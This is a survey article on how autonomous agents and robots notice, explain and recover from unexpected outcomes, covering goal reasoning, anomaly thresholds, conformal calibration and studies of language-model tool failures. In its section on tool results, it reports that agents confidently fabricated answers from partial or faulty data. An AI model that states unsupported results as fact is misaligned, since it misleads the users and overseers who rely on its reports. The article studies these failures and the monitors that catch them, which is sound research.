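# Recognising and recovering from unexpected outcomes in autonomous agents that learn from experience

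## What an unexpected outcome is, and the steps an agent takes in response

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that plays a strategy game, and a language model with permission to spend money in an online shop. All of them act on predictions of what their actions will do, and some of those predictions turn out false. Research on recovery covers how an agent can notice the failure, find its cause, respond without making matters worse, and do better the next time.

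Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, and an *observation* is the part of it that the agent receives. An *action* is something the agent can do to change the state, and a *reward* is a number that scores the result. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each situation. A *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, combines states, actions and rewards with the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Real agents usually have to guess the state from observations, so an agent can act sensibly on everything it saw and still be wrong about the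 world.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the software that runs the tool calls the model writes and returns the results as text. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a loop that alternates between model turns and tool executions, and calls the first request that carries a failed result back to the model a "decision step". At that point, the model chooses its next action from the text it has received, and it cannot see the shop's database directly.

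An *expectation* is a prediction the agent can check about what will be true after an action. A *discrepancy* is a difference between an expectation and what the agent observes.

### One failed order, five possible causes

Suppose an agent writes a block of code with three calls: add an item to a basket, create a delivery address, and place the order. The third call returns an error. The agent receives only the error, although the basket and the address book have already changed. A block that fails after some of its actions have taken effect is a *partial execution*. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give this example in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, a study of agents in AppWorld, a test environment where agents write Python code against simulated applications backed by databases. In 13,988 recorded runs, they found 1,897 failed blocks with at least one data-changing call before the failing line.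 In 70.6% of those cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same calls again.

That is sometimes the right thing to do, depending on why the order failed. Several different situations can produce the same error message.

The error may be random. If the shop's server was just overloaded for a second, nothing in the agent's information was false, and the same call would probably work now. Retrying is still risky, because *Same Error, Different Recovery* points out that a timeout does not establish that the operation failed, so the order may already exist.

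An unexpected outcome can also occur because the agent is wrong about the current facts. For example, its plan may rely on a saved card that expired last month, even though the shop works as the agent's model predicts. *PORA* (2026), a paper on when extra reasoning helps language-model agents, contains ordering rules for AppWorld that guard against this. They require the agent to read the registered cards and addresses before ordering, select a card that has not expired, and register the user's own address if the shop lacks it. One of the rules, that "an execution failure is a new observation, not permission to guess," applies to unexpected outcomes generally.

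A faulty action produces the same visible failure. In this case, the card is fine and the agent's facts are right, but its code passes the card's last four digits where the call needs the card's identifier. Repeating the call unchanged will fail every time, and gathering more facts about the card will not help.

The world may also have changed. Suppose the shop has introduced a confirmation step before every order, so that code which worked yesterday will fail from now on. A lasting change that the agent's model does not contain is a *novelty*. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, use the word more broadly, for anything outside the categories an agent has learned, but they usefully distinguish novelty from outliers and surprises. A chief executive's salary is an outlier among the salaries of a company's staff, but nobody finds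 it novel. A surprise is an event that was improbable in its context, and it can also be familiar. Novelty also depends on the observer, since the confirmation step is new to this agent but familiar to the shop's engineers.

Finally, the task may be impossible, for example because none of the user's cards can cover the price. The plan has then reached an *impasse*, a point at which it cannot continue, and rewriting the code will not help. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes ActorSim, a goal-reasoning system that responds to an impasse by deferring the goal until conditions change or, at worst, dropping it and forming a new one. An agent working for a person has a further option, *escalation*, which means stopping and handing the problem over with a report of what has and has not happened.

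These categories overlap, since an expired card is also a small change in the world, and other researchers divide them differently. *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* (Schmill, Josyula and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes errors in the model that predicts what will happen from errors in the procedures the agent follows, which roughly separates the expired card from the wrong parameter. It also includes sensor failure, which is easy to forget. For example, the order may have gone through and the error message may be false.

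An agent need not respond to every discrepancy. If the order succeeds but delivery will take a day longer than predicted, the agent usually doesn't need to do anything, but the delay matters if the item is a birthday present. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* (Paisner, Cox and colleagues, 2014) argues that, given an agent's current goals and mission, some anomalies are not problems and some problems do not deserve attention. A *problem* is a discrepancy that threatens the agent's goals or limits, so a program cannot identify one from the size of the prediction error alone.

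### Three traditions of recovery

Control engineers call this work *fault detection, isolation and recovery*. To detect a fault, the monitoring system subtracts a model's prediction of a sensor reading from the actual reading. The difference is called the *residual*, and a residual above a set threshold counts as a fault. Isolation identifies the type of fault and the part that has it. Recovery returns the machine to a stable condition by switching off the faulty unit, switching to a spare, or putting the whole system into a safe mode with limited functions. In one design for an aircraft's elevator controls, a rule in a truth table turns off a particular actuator when the first hydraulic system has a fault. Engineers decide in advance which response goes with which fault, so the method suits a machine whose parts are known and whose purpose stays the same.

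*Goal-driven autonomy*, which came out of research on automated planning, lets an agent change its goals. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presented an early example, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018) explains that the planner must generate the expected state of the world after each action as well as the actions themselves, because otherwise the agent has nothing to compare its observations with. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) lists the controller's four tasks: identify discrepancies, generate explanations, generate goals, and manage the agent's goals.

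In *Goal Reasoning*, a workshop volume edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila in 2013, Cox gives the example of a mother who expects her baby to be calm but observes that it is crying. Hunger or a dirty nappy would explain the crying. She checks the nappy, rules that out, and settles on hunger. Her new goal is the negation of that cause, a baby that is not hungry, and her plan is to fetch a bottle and feed it. Forming the goal is rarely this easy. Cox also imagines a logistics company whose planes stand unloaded because the dockers are on strike over pay and bad conditions. The explanation does not determine which cause in this chain to negate, so the new goal could be to raise wages or to bring in strike-breakers.

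Explaining an unexpected outcome can let an agent address its cause. Paisner and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where the agent builds houses from blocks and a hidden arsonist sets blocks alight. One version of the agent generated a goal to put out each fire. Another retrieved a causal explanation, inferred an arsonist, and generated a goal to catch him. When the group later varied how often fires broke out, the agent that only put out fires did worse as they became more common, until it scored about the same as an agent that ignored them. The agent that went after the arsonist kept a near-perfect score. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of explanation, since the arsonist pattern was already in the agent's library. Without it, the agent would have had to find a suitable pattern or keep putting out fires.

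*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) continues the work on goal reasoning. It uses one planning formalism for forming, refining and reformulating goals, so an agent does not need a separate mechanism to handle a discrepancy during execution.

In the *metacognitive loop*, an agent monitors its own performance. Anderson and Perlis's *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005) describes three steps: note that something is amiss, assess the anomaly, and guide a solution into place. Their favourite example is a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American robot race, which kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If the vehicle had expected to move forward, it would have noticed the problem without knowing anything about fences. The same expectation would also have let it notice if it got stuck in mud, whereas better fence detection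 would have helped only with fences. Anderson and Perlis argue that noticing a problem can help an agent even when it cannot tell what is wrong, as long as it can ask for help, try something else, or give up and work on another task.

An agent has reason to monitor its own performance rather than the whole world, because the world is vast and the agent's performance measures are few and known. However, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) concede in *The metacognitive loop I* that an agent that monitors only its performance will miss a change that creates a better option without making the current one worse.

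The three loops line up fairly well.

| What the agent has to do | Fault detection, isolation and recovery | Goal-driven autonomy | Metacognitive loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the discrepancy | Detection | Detect a discrepancy | Note |
| Find the cause | Isolation | Explain it | Assess |
| Choose a response | Recovery, usually by a prepared rule | Form a goal, select among goals | Assess and guide |
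| Carry it out | Recovery | Plan and act | Guide |

The last column has an untidy cell because the papers divide the steps differently. Anderson and colleagues have the agent weigh its options during "assess", whereas Schmill and colleagues use that step only for causes and severity and leave the choice of response to "guide". Schmill and colleagues treat diagnosis separately because earlier versions of their system went straight from symptom to response. This worked badly as a general scheme, since one symptom can point to several failures and some failures only show up through a combination of symptoms. In the newer version, the agent ranks its hypotheses, tries the response with the highest expected value, and monitors the result. If the trouble persists, it rates that response lower and tries the next.

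The traditions differ in what they would change after the failed order. A fault-recovery rule would switch to a backup card. A goal-driven agent might adopt the new goal of having a valid card on file. A metacognitive monitor might flag the agent's model of the ordering call as out of date and have the agent learn the call again.

### What learning adds, and what it can fix in place

Instead of having the agent take these steps, a designer could write a response for each error they foresee. *Self adjusting autonomous systems* calls that approach intractable because the classes of situation would have to cover every possible failure. A default response makes this less of a problem. The hotel-greeting robot that Liu and colleagues use as an example reports to a member of staff when it cannot characterise what it sees. That keeps the robot out of trouble, but it doesn't learn to handle unfamiliar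 objects, however many it meets.

An agent that learns can respond differently the second time it meets a problem. Bobrow and others, in a volume edited by Aha and colleagues, describe a simulated car that meets an ice patch for the first time while turning a corner. With its monitoring layer off, the car loses grip, turns the wheel further, and hits a building. With the layer on, the agent suspends its route, steers in the direction of the slide and brakes, overshoots the turning, and plans a new way to its destination. It then compares the slide with ordinary driving, identifies the ice as the new element, and adds ice to its list of hazards. The next time it meets ice, it drives around it. This is a brief demonstration in a sparse simulated town, and the inference was easy because ice was the only unfamiliar thing on the road. The agent could have wrongly learned to avoid road signs if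 an unfamiliar one had also been there.

Schmill and colleagues distinguish *recovery*, which lets the agent proceed, from *repair*, which stops the problem from happening again. In one example, a user tells a train-control program to send "the Boston train" to New York. Several trains are in Boston, and the program picks the wrong one. The user objects, "No, send the Boston train." The original program sent the same train again. Schmill and colleagues' own system recovers by dropping the user's earlier request, which removes the contradiction but not its cause. It questions its assumption that any Boston train would do only after the user complains a second time.

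The most careful of these early experiments measured how strongly a learner should react. Anderson and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step the learner updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how fast new experience overrides old. The bracket is a residual, the value the step turned out to have minus the value in the table. A Q-learner therefore already adjusts to surprises, but slowly. The learner moved around an 8 × 8 grid with two reward squares. After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards. They tested 22 different changes, with 20 runs each, and measured reward as a fraction of the best achievable. The plain learner averaged 0.530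 after the change. A version that discarded its whole table after three unexpected rewards averaged 0.545. A version that estimated the severity of the change averaged 0.567. It started over after large changes and only explored more after small ones.

Those gains are small on average but large for drastic changes. They are negative for trivial changes when the learner can respond only by starting over. The team also set the severity scores by hand, so the learner learned the grid but not its *recovery policy*, the rule that selects actions after a discrepancy. Still, matching the response to the severity of the change worked better than ignoring the change or always reacting the same way.

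In the same experiments, when the team made the detector more sensitive, some runs went through three or four policies although the experimenters had changed the world only once. One restart responded to the real change, but the others were over-reactions to minor fluctuations and discarded knowledge that was still good. The experiments also show how a learner comes to repeat a mistake when its behaviour keeps it from finding evidence against what it has learned. After a square that used to carry a penalty began to carry a reward, the learner kept avoiding it and almost never discovered the change. With random exploration on 5% of moves and four directions to choose from, a learner next to the square had about a 1% chance per move of stepping onto it by accident.

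Language-model agents have versions of both problems. *Sentry* (2026) gives examples from WebShop, a simulated online store, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B as the agent. In one example, a fixed warning against repetition got the agent out of a loop of identical searches. In a later task, the same warning fired when the agent had correctly selected product options but the page had not changed. The agent navigated away and bought the item without the options. That set-up stores no lessons, so the agent could make the same mistake again. In the other example, the agent carried recovery rules from one task into the next, where it identified a matching item but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. These traces were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often either failure occurs.

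In the failed order example, suppose that on an earlier job the first call had failed before anything took effect, and the agent had successfully placed the order by running the whole block again. It stores the rule that when an order fails, it should run the block again. On the next job, the third call fails. The agent follows the rule, which adds a second copy of the item to the basket, and the order goes through for two items instead of one. If the agent's test of success checks only whether an order exists (a common, badly specified goal), its records now show two successes for the rule and no failures.

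## Noticing that an outcome differs from the prediction

The agent that bought two items instead of one checked only that an order existed. It could have found the mistake by checking what the order contained. For an agent to notice a failure, its designer has to decide in advance which facts the agent should predict and check, and how far an observation may differ from the prediction before the agent raises an alarm.

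### Which facts to check

Planning programs describe each action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and its *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) uses these descriptions to define several kinds of expectation. To see how they differ, suppose an agent has to buy a lamp and a bulb as two separate orders, and it has already ordered the lamp.

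With *immediate expectations*, the agent checks the preconditions and effects of the current action. Before ordering the bulb, it confirms that the bulb is in the basket and the card is valid. Afterwards, it confirms that the bulb order exists. These checks detect a failed action. But if the shop has cancelled the lamp order, the agent won't notice, because ordering a bulb doesn't depend on having a lamp. According to Dannenhauer and colleagues, systems that execute plans often check immediate expectations by default.

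An agent can instead keep a running list, C, of everything its actions have achieved. The list starts empty, and each action a updates it:

C ← (C without the facts that a makes false) plus the facts that a makes true

After both purchases, C contains the lamp order and the bulb order, so an agent that checks the whole list discovers the cancellation. The contents of C are called *informed expectations*. They leave out facts that the agent relies on but didn't cause. For example, the user's card was valid before the agent started, so the card's validity isn't in C, and the agent learns that the card has expired only when it is about to pay.

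*Goal regression* covers such facts by working backwards from the goal. The list R starts as the goal, and the agent updates it for each remaining action, from the last to the next:

R ← (R without the facts that a makes true) plus the preconditions of a

The goal here is that both orders exist. Stepping back over "order the bulb" removes the bulb order from R and adds two facts, that the bulb is in the basket and that the card is valid. Stepping back over "add the bulb to the basket" replaces the basket fact with the fact that the shop has the bulb in stock. The agent should therefore check now that the lamp order exists, the card is valid and the bulb is in stock. It then finds the expired card before adding the bulb to the basket, which avoids a partial execution.

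R is the shortest sufficient list, but it only covers one plan. Suppose the agent saved a gift voucher earlier and the current plan doesn't use it. If the payment card fails and the agent makes a new plan that uses the voucher, it won't have been checking that the voucher is still there, as it would have with the running list.

An agent could also use *eager expectations*, which means checking everything it believes about the world. The agent then misses the fewest discrepancies, but it does the most checking and raises alarms about facts irrelevant to its task.

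According to *Execution Monitoring*, a survey by Fritz (2005), goal regression was used in the program that ran plans on Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s. Before every action, the program checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the last step alone would achieve it, then whether the last two steps would, and so on. Searching backwards in this way, it carried out the first step whose conditions held. Shakey therefore skipped any work that someone had already done, and repeated a step that had no effect, because that step's conditions still held. Fritz points out that the repetition can go on forever when the model is wrong about what the action does. The agent therefore needs to notice when the same failure keeps happening, as well as noticing each failure.

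Dannenhauer and colleagues compared these expectations in two simulated worlds. In Marsworld, an agent must get enough beacons, fires or flares going at once, and any of these can go out after the agent has moved on. In Blockscraft, the agent builds a ten-block tower while other, unseen agents take blocks away. Looking at anything out of view counts against the agent. In the first experiment, with 1,000 random scenarios per world, agents that checked only preconditions, or only the current action, failed at most of their goals while believing they had achieved them. Agents with informed or eager expectations achieved all their goals, and the informed ones did much less looking than the eager ones.

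In the second experiment, every agent could check at the end whether it had reached its goal and continue if it had not. All of them eventually succeeded, so the figures show how much looking they needed, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| What the agent checks, and how often | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions only | 15.05 | 13.26 |
| Preconditions and effects of the current action | 15.68 | 16.04 |
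| Running list, after every action | 9.63 | 20.38 |
| Running list, every 2 actions | 5.12 | 11.50 |
| Running list, every 5 actions | 3.22 | 4.64 |
| Running list, every 10 actions | 4.39 | 6.13 |
| Running list, every 20 actions | 7.34 | 8.11 |
| Running list, only when the goal seems complete | 15.06 | 13.31 |

Checking every five actions took the least sensing effort overall in both worlds. Agents that checked less often needed more sensing later because they repeatedly concluded too early that they had finished. The number five probably has no wider significance, and Dannenhauer and colleagues expect faster-changing worlds to need more frequent checks. The measure also counts only sensing effort, and leaves out the damage that an agent spending money or cutting tissue can do in the four actions between a failure and the next check.

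### Turning a residual into an alarm

Those facts are all either true or false, but many predictions are numbers, and a measured number almost never matches its prediction exactly. Dannenhauer and colleagues mention an underwater vehicle whose software predicts an upper and a lower bound for quantities such as speed, so that small variations don't count as discrepancies. Deciding where to put the bounds is difficult.

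Suppose a robot predicts a reading of 0.50 from a pressure sensor in its gripper and observes 0.62. The residual is 0.12. Whether that is large depends on how much the residual varies when everything is working. If its standard deviation in normal operation is 0.04, then

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.04 = 3

and the reading is three standard deviations too high. If normal residuals follow a bell curve, one at least this far from zero, in either direction, turns up about once in 370 readings. An alarm at z = 3 therefore suits an agent that takes ten readings a day. A robot that takes ten readings a second would have a false alarm about every 37 seconds.

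Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but makes small, lasting faults harder to find. Suppose the gripper has worn slightly and now reads 0.54 where the model predicts 0.50. Each reading has z = 1, and about a third of normal readings are at least that far off, so none of them looks alarming. What gives the fault away is that the readings are all off in the same direction. A *cumulative-sum test* adds up the evidence:

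S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − 0.5), with an alarm when S reaches 4

The 0.5 is an allowance that pulls the sum back down during normal operation, when residuals average zero. Taking the maximum with zero stops the sum from going negative in a quiet period, which would hide a later fault. With the worn gripper, each step adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so S reaches 4 at step 8. Real readings would scatter around 0.54, so the alarm could come a few steps earlier or later. A single reading of z = 3 adds only 2.5 and does not set off the alarm, so it makes sense to run both tests. Catching a downward drift takes a second sum, with the sign of z reversed.

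Both tests assume that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the next, and that normal behaviour stays the same over time. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, argue that these assumptions often don't hold on robots. For example, a cumulative sum registers a slow, harmless wobble as drift. The two-armed robots in their study also have eight cameras and produce 52 readings of their own position and movement at each moment, and nobody can write down the mean and standard deviation of a normal camera image. In recent work, researchers therefore train a model to reduce all this data to one score, which rises as the situation becomes less like normal operation.

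A designer still has to decide how much of the score's history to use. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared three options in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Judging each moment separately flagged most successful runs as failures. Adding up all the scores since the start of the run could be more accurate, but the alarms came much later, largely because nothing was subtracted from the total as the run went on and failed runs, which last longer, accumulated a higher one. Adding up only the most recent scores worked best overall.

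### Setting the threshold from successful runs

When a bell curve can't be assumed, the threshold has to come from data. *Conformal calibration* needs only successful runs, which is useful because failures are rare, varied and expensive to stage. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used it with 19 successful runs for each task and an error rate α of 5%.

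They scored every moment of each of the 19 runs, kept each run's highest score, and sorted these peaks from lowest to highest. With N runs, the threshold is the peak at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here N = 19 and α = 0.05, so the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold is the highest peak. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a new run's score exceeds the threshold.

If nothing sets a new successful run apart from the 19 calibration runs, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has it with a probability of 1/20, or 5%. This holds for any score, good or bad, whatever its distribution. At that rate, a robot that completes 200 normal runs a day may have about 10 false alarms, and a person may have to look at each. Cutting the rate to 1% takes at least 99 successful calibration runs.

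The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the designer might have collected, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. If all 19 peaks fall in the lower 90% of what normal runs produce, more than 10% of normal runs will set off the alarm. The chance of that is 0.9 to the power 19, or about 14%, so roughly one designer in seven would see more than 20 false alarms a day on average instead of 10.

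The guarantee also covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues note that theirs bounds false alarms but not how many failures the detector misses.

The method assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. This assumption is called *exchangeability*, and it means that shuffling the order of the runs, old and new, would not change their probabilities. Successive moments within a run are not exchangeable, so the method reduces each run to its peak score. Ward and colleagues list changed surroundings, a different operator, worn hardware and drifting sensors as things that break the assumption between runs. Learning breaks it too, since an agent that has updated its policy no longer behaves as it did during calibration. Huang and colleagues found that even the policy's own successful runs had median peak scores 2.2 to 8.4%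 lower than the human demonstrations it had learned from, so they calibrated on the policy's runs instead. Their finding suggests that a robot needs recalibrating whenever it is retrained.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found that failure detectors with thresholds set under normal conditions can become unreliable when conditions change. In simulation, the thresholds still worked when they moved a camera 10 cm partway through a run. On real robots, they crumpled the towel that one robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar spatula next to it. In another task, they gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill when it had only seen white and grey ones. Most detectors got worse with these thresholds, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but a robot that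 keeps failing there supplies few of them. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

### How well robot failure detectors work

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores for detecting failures in robots that had learned by imitating people. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, so guessing gets 50%. The balanced accuracy of the best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Accuracy in practice is probably lower, because a designer has to choose a score before knowing which will be best. The most consistent score, logpZO, learns what the robot's observations look like in successful runs. Another score, STAC, has the policy generate 256 possible action sequences at each step and checks whether they agree with those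 from the previous step. STAC took 1.45 seconds a step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and usually flagged a failure only after a successful run would have finished.

A detector that reacts to anything unfamiliar will interrupt a robot that is coping well, so Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's possible next actions are also scattered, a sign that the policy has no clear course of action. Across five tasks, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC, and raised the alarm on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. It caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs, far more than the permitted error rates of 1 to 10%.

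One reason is that these results come from a version with a simpler threshold, which varies over the run and is not covered by the conformal guarantee. A version with the guarantee had the same balanced accuracy. It flagged 16% of successful runs and caught 72% of failures, taking until 47% of the allowed time to detect them. Its false alarm rate was still higher than the guarantee permits, perhaps because the tests included conditions that the calibration runs did not. If either warning alone triggers an alarm, the simpler threshold catches nearly every failure but also flags 95% of successful runs.

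Other detectors use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the robot's next sensor readings from its earlier readings and its actions. Ward and colleagues trained one on normal runs only and used it to compute two scores. Prediction error is the difference between the forecast and the next sensor readings. Uncertainty is how spread out the forecast is, which the monitor can compute before the outcome arrives. Both scores outperformed five other detection methods in tests that included a simulated block-pushing task and recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in data centres. Their detector found 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters.

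Huang and colleagues got very different results when they compared scores on a surgical robot. Their tests had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones over four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. These are the results with the camera on the robot's wrist:

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| How poorly the observed result fits the model's range of normal results | 95.6% | 2.5% |
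| The same, without telling the model the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| A vision-language model watching the video | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Uncertainty | 4.1% | 0.0% |

The top score, prediction error and uncertainty all come from the same world model, so they differ in how the monitor uses it. Prediction error compares the result with a single forecast, but there are many good ways to pick up a needle, so a successful run can differ from the forecast as much as a failed one. When the needle slipped in the gripper, the top score caught all 20 cases and prediction error caught none. Uncertainty depends only on the forecast, so it doesn't reflect what actually happened.

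The top score avoids both problems. The world model learns to turn random noise into plausible images of the next moment, given recent images and the robot's commands. To score a real image, the monitor runs this process in reverse and measures how far the resulting noise lies from the centre of the noise distribution. Any normal result should land fairly near the centre, even if it wasn't the most likely one. Badly placed thresholds don't explain the gap between this score and prediction error. When Huang and colleagues set thresholds in hindsight to allow 5% false alarms on each task, prediction error caught 29.1% of failures and the top score caught 96.9%.

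The 4.1% figure for uncertainty is weaker evidence against Ward and colleagues than it looks. Their model learns to output its own uncertainty, whereas Huang and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the spread of 16 samples from a model built for another purpose.

The 95.6% detection rate falls to 46.2% with a fixed camera, which has a poorer view of the instrument tip. The team caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, for example by forcing the gripper open. The detector caught 98.7% of those, but 87.8% of the failures the robot produced by itself. The tests used only synthetic tissue.

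The detector raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, counting only the failures it caught. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. The real robot updates its commands about ten times a second, so about ten more commands go out during a one-second delay.

*Foresight* (2026) also scores failures with a world model that takes the robot's actions into account, and finds this most useful on longer tasks. Its detector learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, so it loses the advantage of needing no failure data. The method also needs a lot of computation, which makes it hard to run on the robot itself or to use for fast movements.

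### Tool results that look normal

Agents that call software tools can notice some failures easily, because a failing tool often returns an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six language models on 24 tasks and made one tool call go wrong partway through. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, though some of those reports were correct, since the test environments produce errors of their own. Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result made no difference. An agent that hasn't predicted what a tool should return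 has little to check the result against.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined how such failures affected agents' final answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Each task had another route to the answer. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Between 6% and 26% of each agent's runs ended in a confident fabrication, in which the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In the remaining runs, the agent usually reported that it could not get the data. For example, one agent that fabricated an answer reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows.

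The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents rarely recovered from a denied permission, but they usually admitted it. They fabricated most often when the tool returned something that looked like an answer. The 38.3% figure for the missing-data fault is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in more than a quarter of the runs where it fired. To confirm that the returned content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault at the same point in the same tasks and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of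 runs with partial data and 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial. The type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of model did, but together they explained about a tenth of it.

Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication was more common among agents that had hardly retried than among those that had retried several times. In what they call *silent ingestion*, the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds on it. When the tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, but this doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication. Partial data never counts as a visible failure, so runs with partial data all fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate.

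Writing out its reasoning seems to help an agent notice unexpected outcomes. When Kaynar and colleagues had the same agents act without written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, although the share of correct answers stayed the same. Kraishan found, however, that models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning from the same agents, whereas Kraishan compared separately trained models. Kraishan also judged noticing by what the agent wrote after the tool result, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

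Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. After an error appeared, a second language model, stronger than any of the agents, could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in the tool outputs and recalculated sums, counts and averages. A language model then checked only whether the answer addressed the question. In an earlier version, the language model judged whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46).

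With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two weakest agents gained the most, which may be partly because a stronger model gave them good advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less but also gave fewer correct answers. A simple instruction not to make up data cut fabrication to 13.7% overall, with almost no drop in correct answers.

Neither the instruction nor the monitor did much about missing data. The instruction left fabrication at about 40%, and the monitor reduced it only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of those runs the monitor never acted, because it responds only to errors and there were none. The code checks couldn't help either, since $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To find that mistake, the agent needs a separate source of information about what to expect, such as a row count requested before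 it adds up the rows. Kaynar and colleagues did not test this, but it is the same kind of check as looking at what an order contains as well as whether it exists.

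## Working out the cause

An agent that compares row counts can tell that data is missing, but not why. Finding the cause takes time and sometimes money, so the agent should first decide whether the discrepancy matters.

### Deciding whether a discrepancy matters

*Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a discrepancy as a problem if the agent has a goal that no plan can achieve while the discrepancy remains. The paper introduces this test with the example of loud music from next door, which is a problem for someone revising for an exam but not for someone doing the laundry. By the same test, an expired card is a problem only if the user has no other way to pay.

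The experiment compared three agents in two simulated worlds, averaging results over 10 runs for each scenario. A baseline agent ignored every discrepancy and kept to its original goals. An eager agent tried to fix every discrepancy, and a problem-recognising agent fixed only those that threatened its goals.

In the first world, an underwater vehicle clears mines so that six ships can cross a harbour along a fixed lane. It expects mines in two areas but also finds them elsewhere. Only mines in the lane threaten the ships. When the vehicle had no head start, few ships got through under any agent. With a head start of 0.5 or 1 second of simulated time, the problem-recognising agent got only slightly more ships through than the eager one on average, but two more when mines were more plentiful. A head start of 1.5 seconds was enough for every agent to finish the clearing it intended to do, so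 a longer one made no difference.

In the second world, the agent runs an institution with a reputation of 500 points and a budget of $4,000, and introduces policies at $25 each. A policy that the staff accept adds 5 points. If they object, the agent can pay to settle the dispute, which leaves its reputation unchanged, or ignore them and lose points, from at most 0.34 for a mild objection to 15 for the strongest. The baseline agent's reputation was negative after 50 policies. The eager agent was slightly ahead of the problem-recognising agent between 50 and 120 policies, but it ran out of money at 140 and its reputation began to fall. The problem-recognising agent still had money, and its reputation kept rising until about 150.

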